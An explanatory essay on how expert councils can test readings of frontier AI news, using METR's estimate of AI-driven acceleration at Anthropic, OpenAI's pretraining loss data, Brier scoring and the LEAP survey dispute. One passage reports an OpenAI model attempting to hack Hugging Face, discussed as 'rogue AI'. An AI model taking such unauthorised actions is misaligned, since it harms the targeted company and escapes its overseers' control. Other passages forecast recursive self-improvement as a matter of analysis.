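# Expert councils for testing interpretations of frontier AI news

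## What expert councils are and what they are asked to test

An expert council is a small group of people, chosen for their knowledge, who discuss a question and give a judgment on it. Governments and companies have long used such groups for advice. A newer use is to test interpretations of news from frontier AI laboratories, the few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. When one of these companies announces a result, well-informed people tend to disagree about its cause and what will happen next. Council members can each assign probabilities to the competing answers, argue about the differences, and later check whose estimates were closest.

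"Panel" is a broader term than "council" and means any selected group of people who give their judgments on request, whether or not they meet. Most of the relevant research is about panels that are not quite councils, such as groups that answer surveys and never talk to each other, so the findings often don't apply directly to councils.

### Four kinds of claim in one piece of news

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was making progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Within days people were arguing about the finding and mixing four kinds of claim: a reported fact, interpretations of it, forecasts and advice.

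The reported fact is a measured speedup in scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that these scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence behind the estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

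A reading is a claim about what caused a news item or what it implies. METR's tentative reading is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts started that year and still updated. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, which also appears in the public index. So perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off boost from the same training method a year later, and AI coding assistants contributed little. Nostalgebraist argues that if AI assistance had added to the earlier boost, the industry's frontier should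 have sped up twice, to about four times the original trend, and it has not.

A reading can also be a long chain of inference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) Cotra treats capabilities as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the algorithmic improvements that make a given amount of computing go further, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to more than double their growth for the total to double. Cotra estimates the needed factor at 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Finding multipliers takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labor. If the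 two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

The squaring depends on how much experiments matter relative to labor. Someone who thinks experiments matter twice as much would have to cube the factor instead, which gives 8 to 27. Much of that range is well above what the staff report, so someone who accepted it might start to doubt that AI explains the whole doubling. The relative weight of labor and experiments is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the dispute.

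Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly says a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems with little human help). Both call the extrapolation naive, and Mowshowitz lists ways it could fail, including wrong estimates and bottlenecks nobody has hit yet.

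Expert councils are also asked to test advice. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper, and mentions stopping the laboratories as an option. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports different advice after a similar disclosure two months earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

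### Which of these a council can test

A council is poorly suited to checking the reported fact, because its members have not seen the redacted data. They can judge how much the result depends on choices in the analysis and ask whether the source has been reliable before, but any further checking requires access to the data.

The forecast is the easiest to test. The members state probabilities, time passes, and the event happens or it doesn't.

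A council could be most useful for testing interpretations, though it can only do so indirectly. Access to the evidence isn't enough to settle them. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations uncertain. But a council can ask how the future would differ if one interpretation were right. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new speed in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If the acceleration compounds, progress should keep getting faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council makes two conditional forecasts: a 70% chance of another large speedup by October 2027 if the acceleration compounds, and a 10% chance if it was a one-off. Seeing the speedup would then multiply the odds in favor of compounding by seven (0.7 / 0.1), while not seeing it would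 divide them by three (0.9 / 0.3). Neither result would prove an interpretation. For example, AI might have caused the first doubling and then run into a bottleneck, so METR's attribution could be right even if no further speedup came.

Advice depends on both values and factual premises, but a council can test only the premises, because no later event can show that a value was mistaken. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that two decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still reach different conclusions, because they face different constraints and weigh harms against benefits differently. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening has little idea whether a given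 policy would change that chance. For the subpoena, a council might ask how likely Anthropic is to publish the redacted evidence within a year if Congress issues one, and how likely if it does not. The difference between the two answers would only partly reflect the subpoena's effect, since a Congress willing to issue one would probably also be pressuring the company in other ways.

### Probabilities and how to score them

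Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's finding, but he was surprised that so many others were. He mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because Greenblatt gave a number, readers can compare his estimate with the result. The main reason to ask a council for probabilities is that nobody can check afterwards who was unsurprised unless people recorded their predictions first.

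The usual way to grade them is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Take the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for both outcomes and comes out twice as large, so it pays to ask which version a published score uses.)

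Suppose a council asks three questions about a new model, and only the event in the first question happens. Ana answers 90%, 70% and 20%. Her squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so her score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Ben leans the same way on every question but answers 100%, 100% and 0%. His squared gaps are 0, 1 and 0, so his score is 0.33. Both leaned the wrong way on the second question, but it added about twice as much to Ben's score as to Ana's. Ben's score is also worse than the 0.25 he would have received for answering 50% to every question.

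Squaring the error also gives forecasters who care about their average score a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. Both exaggerating for effect and hedging to look prudent therefore worsen the score on average. However, someone who wants to come first in a contest may do better by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

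Calibration is a related measure of how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. A forecaster can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. If three of ten events occur, a person who said 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A person who said 90% for those three and 10% for the other seven gets a much better 0.01, even though their calibration is slightly off (their "90%" events happened every time). A report on a council should give both calibration and the Brier score.

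Telling skill from luck also takes many questions. With ten independent forecasts at 70%, a calibrated person should expect seven events to happen, give or take about one and a half, so five or nine would not be unusual. AI forecasting has few resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses, and the questions people care about most, such as when AI will match humans at most work, may take years to resolve.

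### The main forms

Organizers can collect expert judgment in several ways, which differ on three points that matter for testing an interpretation. The table describes typical practice, though individual projects vary.

| Form | Do members meet? | Do they give numbers? | Does anyone score them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated survey panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | No, each answers alone | Yes | Yes, as questions resolve |
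| Delphi study (rounds of anonymous answers with feedback) | Usually not | Often, as ratings, dates or probabilities | Seldom |
| Facilitated meeting | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |
| Adversarial collaboration (opponents design a test together) | Yes, often over weeks or months | Sometimes | The agreed test does part of this work |
| Commissioned forecasting team | Usually, often online | Yes | Usually |
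| Standing advisory council | Yes, regularly | Seldom | No |

A council that tests interpretations of the news needs a yes in all three columns, and the commissioned forecasting team comes closest. But its members are often generalists with good forecasting records, and an interpretation like Cotra's depends on details of AI research that a generalist may have to take on trust.

Much expert discussion of AI news is looser than anything in the table. The website AIhub (2026) runs a "coffee corner" in which academics discuss a news story. In November 2026 five of them discussed "rogue AI", after an OpenAI model attempted to hack the AI company Hugging Face. The moderator asked how concerned people should be and whether the word "rogue" is justified. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought it was, in some sense, and compared the case to a program that damages a person's files before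 they can stop it. The comparison helps readers, but the answers to the moderator's questions depend partly on values and on how "rogue" is defined, so no later event could show that Dietterich was right or wrong.

### The Golden Gate Institute and The Curve

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank that convenes experts and publishes analysis for a general audience, has the stated purpose closest to testing interpretations. Its founders are Steve Newman, whose startup became Google Docs, Rachel Weinberg and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman. *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, a post in the institute's newsletter, Second Thoughts, explains what prompted it. The scenario *AI 2027*, whose authors include a former OpenAI employee and a superforecaster (someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments), had projected superintelligence in as little as three years.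 At about the same time, a podcast interview with two researchers from the institute Epoch AI was titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman had worked in technology for forty years and spent much of each day following AI, but he could not work out how the two views related.

Some of the gap may come from definitions. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. The 69-year difference came from asking about a capability in one case and its economic deployment in the other. Definitions can't explain the whole gap, though, because superintelligence is the harder of the two targets and had the earlier date. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organization, often reach very different conclusions.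 A discussion might locate the disagreement that definitions don't explain.

According to Second Thoughts, the institute selects a topic, assembles a group, does background work so that the discussion can have a goal, and publishes the results as often as possible. One early meeting led to a post on the human activities that AI systems still did badly. The founders let competing takes accumulate instead of trying to be first with the news. They then look for the questions underlying the disagreement, which amounts to a search for cruxes. The description doesn't mention probabilities or later scoring.

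The Curve, the institute's annual conference in Berkeley, is the largest of its meetings. The first, in 2024, drew 220 people, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) gives a planned attendance of 250 for that year. People attend by invitation or application, and the organizers aim for a mixture of views, fields and spheres of influence. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the page for the October 2026 event, describes a planned mix of laboratory researchers, labor leaders, accelerationists and safety advocates. The organizers give small-group conversation priority over talks. Some sessions run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

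Selection and anonymity limit what the conference can test. The organizers describe the attendees as sharing an expectation that AI will be transformative. That may well be correct, but agreement among them is weak evidence for it, because people who doubted it were less likely to attend. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, heard many predictions with dates attached. Most people he spoke with seemed to accept that AI could take over running AI research during 2027, with three to six months left before that process began. One panel assumed clearly superhuman capabilities by the third quarter of 2027. Helen Toner, who runs a research center on technology and security, was willing to be named and guessed that a minimal form of superintelligence was five to ten years away. Many of the others came without names, so nobody can go back in 2028 and grade them. Anonymity probably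 helps people speak more freely, and a council could get some of the same benefit by publishing numerical forecasts under code names and keeping the list of who is who private.

Most of the praise for the conference comes from quotations that the organizers chose for their own pages. Second Thoughts does link to one attendee's list of things he changed his mind about after talking to people outside his usual circles. That is better evidence than praise like "smash success" because it shows that the conversations changed someone's views, though not whether his new views are more accurate.

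### Groups that advise and set agendas

Other bodies look similar but have a different job. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, convened its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023 with 54 experts from at least 21 countries. The group was to review possible risks and benefits, choose which to prioritize, develop scenarios and then make recommendations for governments. At the first meeting, members agreed to respect diverging views and not force a consensus. They disagreed about how much to rely on scenarios and conditional claims, and whether to discuss values before or after making policy recommendations.

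The nonprofit Partnership on AI has a smaller group, the *SAIGE Council*, with 13 listed members from fields such as economics, philosophy and computer science. Partnership on AI's chief executive chairs the council. The members advise on the organization's strategic plan and are to help write a public roadmap. Their mandate also includes building "an evidence-based consensus on the current state of AI". The OECD group, by contrast, wants to keep disagreements visible.

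Neither group's stated task includes assigning probabilities to interpretations of a particular announcement, so it would be unfair to fault them for not doing it. Setting an agenda means choosing what deserves attention, and a group can do that well even if its members have badly calibrated views about next year's models. Excellent views about those models also don't guarantee a good agenda.

### What kind of evidence exists

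No published study appears to have tested expert councils on AI news under controlled conditions. Researchers could give the same stories to councils and to experts working alone, collect probability forecasts from both, and compare their Brier scores a year later. This would not be very expensive, so the lack of studies may just reflect how new the practice is.

A more similar method uses language models in place of people. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), each model received the written reasons and probabilities of two other forecasters before the second round. The prompt instructed the model to review those arguments and give an updated forecast, with no obligation to change anything. This design isolates the exchange of reasons, but it also removes much of what makes human councils hard to run, such as members' wish to protect their employers or their deference to senior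 colleagues.

The evidence on human councils is scattered across accounts by organizers and participants, accuracy records from survey panels and forecasting tournaments, and experiments on single steps such as discussion or averaging estimates. A council could also build its own record fairly quickly by asking about the coming months rather than the arrival of superintelligence. Thirty stories with four questions each would give 120 resolved forecasts, but answers about the same announcement tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective number of independent forecasts would be closer to thirty than to 120.

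## Turning a news story into questions with checkable answers

Before a council can build a scored record, the organizer has to turn each story into questions that later events will answer. The organizer first writes down the reported fact and who reported it, then at least two rival readings and the observations on which they differ. This comes before writing the questions because the first ones that come to mind are often easy to check but irrelevant to the dispute. Each observation then needs a date and resolution criteria, the written rule that decides how a question turned out. Finally, the organizer tests the wording on someone outside the group.

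OpenAI's release of its pretraining loss record in November 2026 is a good story to practice on because people offered several competing explanations within about a week.

### The fact and its source

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers measure success at this. They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

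In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published these figures for OpenAI's models and argued that AI companies should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, according to a short summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

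A council's statement of the fact should specify whose data, whose fit, and what text are involved. It should not say that AI progress has become seven times faster. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A question about loss therefore can't settle a dispute about capability.

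"Seven times faster" compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI's base models (the models as they come out of pretraining) hardly improved. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, at least as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored barely better than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Any explanation of the speedup in 2026 also has to account for the slow progress before it.

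### Rival readings

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) explains both by arguing that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power for larger training runs. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and the bend in METR's plot falls at almost the same time. Gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on and thinks METR should have included it.

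Mowshowitz says that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. If that's right, some of the fall in 2026 just returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached by building a bigger model.

A second reading is that AI systems are now doing enough of the research to speed it up. This reading extends an argument Cotra made about Anthropic, and somebody would have to show that it also applies to OpenAI's pretraining. Mowshowitz takes the OpenAI data as further evidence that progress is accelerating and likely to continue, but that is a weaker claim, since acceleration can have causes other than AI doing research.

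The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. He also passes on a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text as well as before has an 11% higher average loss per token, for instance 1.01 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch would have hidden some real progress around 2024 and made the later bend look sharper. It would not explain the steep fall since February 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

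Better training data could also explain the fall. This reading is constructed too, and it draws on an experiment by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of training text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. Newer data improved training efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes only 3.7-fold. Their models were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. But OpenAI tests its models on code, and Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous things companies adjust. Adding code could lower the loss on OpenAI's test without making the models much better at predicting anything else.

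These explanations can all be partly true. For example, AI assistants may have helped OpenAI catch up. So it helps to word each explanation as a claim about the main cause, or to ask members what share of the fall they attribute to each.

A broad interpretation may need to be split into narrower claims before anyone can test it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) does this with METR's assessment of Anthropic, separating the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The second claim depends on a loop with three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort (which also needs computing power), and more effort produces better models. Davidson became much more confident in the link from models to labor, but only slightly more confident that extra labor keeps adding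 to research effort when computing power is scarce. A council that asked only about the whole loop would miss that difference.

### Observations that separate the readings

The next step is to ask what each reading implies about things nobody has seen yet. The entries in this table are rough inferences from the four readings, and supporters of those readings might state some of them differently.

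| Observation | AI assistance | Catching up | More code in the training data | Measurement artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss through 2027 | Keeps falling at the new rate or faster | Slows once the backlog of ideas and computing power runs out | Slows once the mix is right | Unclear |
| Loss at other companies | Similar bends wherever staff rely on strong AI | No reason for a bend at the same time | No reason for a bend at the same time | Depends on each company's test |
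| Loss on text other than code | Also falls steeply | Also falls steeply | Falls much less | May show no bend |

Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would show whether OpenAI used more compute or got a lower loss from the same amount. It would help less with the question of AI assistance, because gw's account also includes two years of research improvements, and better algorithms look the same on the plot whether people or AI systems found them.

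Part of the comparison with other companies became available almost at once, when Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4. Loss falls over time in both. Before that date, a council could have asked its members whether Anthropic's curve would bend in early 2026. Google's curve would still make a fair test if Google publishes it.

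Asking whether Anthropic would publish a curve by the end of the year would also have been easy, but it would have done little to settle the dispute. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on the company to publish one, and the answer came four days later. The question would have tested the members' knowledge of Anthropic, and the company's willingness to publish is almost no evidence of why OpenAI's loss fell.

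### How far an answer should move people

Suppose a council member thinks AI assistance and catching up are equally likely to be the main cause, and for simplicity ignores the other readings. The council is considering a question about whether OpenAI's loss will fall by at least another 0.10 by the end of 2027. The member gives this a 70% chance if AI assistance is the main cause and a 20% chance if OpenAI was catching up. (The numbers are illustrative.)

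Half of 70% is 35% and half of 20% is 10%, so the member should give the further fall a 45% chance overall. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of AI assistance as the share of that 45% that came from the AI-assistance side:

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10) = 78%

If it does not happen, the corresponding figures are 15% and 40%:

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40) = 27%

The two results, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the original 50%. This provides a check on a member's answers, because someone who says either outcome would make them more confident in their own reading has made a mistake.

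Even an informative observation might not end an argument. Two members could accept the same 70% and 20% but start out 90% and 10% confident in AI assistance. If the further fall happens, they move to 97% and 28%. Their gap shrinks only from 80 points to 69, and a council would need several more observations of this strength to bring them together. When the council can't ask about everything, it can favor the questions whose answers should move its members most. Decision theorists call this expected benefit the value of information.

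### The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

Organizers can also ask people in advance which evidence would change their minds. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts on forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, which METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Two of the experts had relevant graduate degrees, three others had done machine learning research, and all had some experience forecasting AI trends. METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general.

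The survey asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, first without conditions and then assuming that AI systems had achieved various results in tests of research ability. METR and the institute defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. More exactly, this growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the new model with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

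The event counts as having happened if, before 2029, effective compute grows by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years (an invented figure), it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that growth in two.

The definition also has to specify when two models perform equally well. Earlier researchers often used perplexity for this, but METR rejected it because it misses the gains from later training, such as those behind reasoning models. The survey instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. This comparison is closer to what people care about, but nobody can look up the answer.

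Without conditions, the median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming that AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave it 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought improvements in post-training were the most likely source of an acceleration and a large speedup in the growth of physical computing power was unlikely.

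METR concludes that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the change came from the superforecasters and because those figures only cover the case in which AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave success a 30% chance, a figure invented for illustration. For the overall forecasts to stay at 20% and 8%, the experts would have to give the acceleration a chance of about 20% if AI failed, and the superforecasters about 4%. That gap is wider than the original one. This is only a rough check, because medians don't have to combine as neatly as one person's probabilities do. An organizer looking for cruxes should therefore ask for forecasts conditional on both success and failure.

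Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that take about a day, did little to change either group's views. Many participants already expected AI to master the benchmark by 2027, and a result that both sides expect can't do much to show which side is right. By Bayes' rule, if a result has a 95% chance under one reading and a 90% chance under the other, someone who gives the first reading a 50% chance should move only to 51% after seeing the result. Some participants also questioned what the score would mean. One thought developers would train their models for the tasks, perhaps without intending to, and another wrote that the benchmark doesn't capture novelty and open-ended planning well.

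Another condition was a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

The groups disagreed most about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, using measures such as a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but a large gap remained because doubling 0.4% only makes it 0.8%.

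The written rationales suggest two sources of disagreement. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, which they expected to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied general intelligence, and they doubted that general intelligence would have these effects, because of physical and technical barriers and human intervention. A follow-up could use a separate question for each step, but it would need more participants. METR calls the results only suggestive, because answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude and some participants seem to have understood the concepts differently.

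The pilot's main question is still open in December 2026. A two-year period must begin by the end of this month to finish before 2029. Davidson writes that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. But METR's assessment covers one company and measures progress with benchmark scores, so it does not show that effective compute is growing at even twice its old pace.

### Dates and resolution criteria

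OpenAI's post contains forecasts that a council has to make more specific before anyone can check them. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He would not be wrong even if none had come by 2030, because he only calls them conceivable. He also expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. That range is precise, but people could argue for years about which capabilities are transformative.

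For the question about OpenAI's loss, a checkable version might read:

> Will OpenAI release a model between December 15, 2026 and December 31, 2027 whose base model has a log-perplexity at least 0.10 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the test text used in *Perplexity and Intelligence*?

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. In the roughly thirteen months from then to the end of 2027, loss would fall by about 0.17 at the new rate and about 0.02 at the old one. A threshold of 0.10 best separates the two trends because it is roughly halfway between them. With a threshold of 0.03, the answer would be yes under almost any reading.

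The criteria then have to cover cases where the answer isn't available. The organizer might count only figures that OpenAI publishes by March 31, 2028. If OpenAI switches to a different test text, the question could still be used if the company scores GPT-6.2 Astra on the new text too. If OpenAI publishes nothing, the organizer can cancel the question or count it as a no.

Canceling the question when OpenAI doesn't publish could leave mostly the cases in which loss fell a lot, because OpenAI may be more willing to publish after a good year. Counting silence as a no would mix a forecast about OpenAI's openness into a forecast about its models. It is probably best to cancel and to ask separately whether OpenAI will publish, so that readers can see how much the missing cases might matter.

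Causes are harder to write into a rule than quantities. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra describes it, overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work rather than to other inputs such as computing power. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, working from METR's public report and the text of the policy, thought the company had already crossed it. People can measure the rate of progress, at least roughly, but they disagree about whether AI is a plausible cause. A council would do better to ask only about the speed and treat the cause as an interpretation to test.

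### Scoring people on what a later panel will say

Some important questions have no natural measurement. In 2030, for example, people may still disagree about whether AI progress since 2025 was rapid. Organizers can handle such questions through intersubjective resolution, in which they later ask a panel for its judgment and score the earlier forecasts against it.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and other groups. The institute gave respondents descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself.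 The institute asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute's report at first described this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

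*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, distinguishes three questions. The report's main text presented the probability that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the probability that panelists will choose "rapid", which titotal takes to mean that it will be their most common choice. The survey itself asked what percentage of panelists will choose it.

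Take a respondent who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The respondent trusts the panel, but not completely: it has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

So someone with a 23% belief should answer 36%. This doesn't require any bias toward "rapid". Even if the panel has only a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the answer should be 28%, because an unlikely event leaves more chances for a false yes than for a false no.

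Asking for a percentage of panelists also makes the best answer depend on the scoring rule. Suppose that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, again 36%. (Titotal's own example, with a panel of 57 and rounded head counts, comes to 35%.) If LEAP used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Respondents would have had to work this out in the middle of a long survey, and titotal doubts that many did. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question.

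The institute's staff defended the design, saying they want to measure the experts' accuracy and can't score an opinion about which scenario came true if people still disagree in 2030. Ezra Karger of the institute also gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers on the panel will say separates his stubbornness from his forecast, and rewards him for forecasting their answers correctly. One of Karger's co-authors defended presenting the answers as probabilities, saying the method relies on the wisdom of the crowd, but agreed that the report should have made clear it was doing this. Karger further argued that the dispute did not much affect the report's five main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that one of 18 questions could not invalidate the report, but considered it a key question because few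 of the others dealt with AI progress broadly.

The institute then corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The report is now accurate, but we still can't tell what the experts believe about AI, because nobody knows which question each of them was answering. A respondent who wrote 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognize it. Someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random between two scenarios would write the same number.

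Titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario, then asking which one the panel will most commonly choose, and what share of panelists will agree if the respondent is right. The institute could score the last two answers but not the first. Asking all three seems clearly worth the extra minute for a council, which has few members and needs to know what each one thinks.

### Trying out the wording

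The LEAP question was three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenarios, and did not repeat the actual question at the end. A trial with one or two outsiders might have caught the problem. In such a trial, the organizer can ask them to restate the question in their own words and then answer it for an imagined case where the right answer is known.

Bouchard's discussion of the survey includes a good case for this, a hypothetical question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since 2025. The volcanologists will all know, so the figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might therefore write 100%, the more likely result. Under LEAP's scoring the best answer is 51%, because that is the average. The method can recover a person's probability when the later panel is unanimous and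 correct, but only if the person knows to answer with an average. An outsider who wrote 100% would have shown the organizers that they needed to explain how to answer.

Small changes in presentation can also have enormous effects. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered as a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. One of LEAP's authors replied that this reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities more than a general effect of wording, which seems fair. Still, a council that asks about extinction or other rare catastrophes should try at least two formats before relying on the answers.

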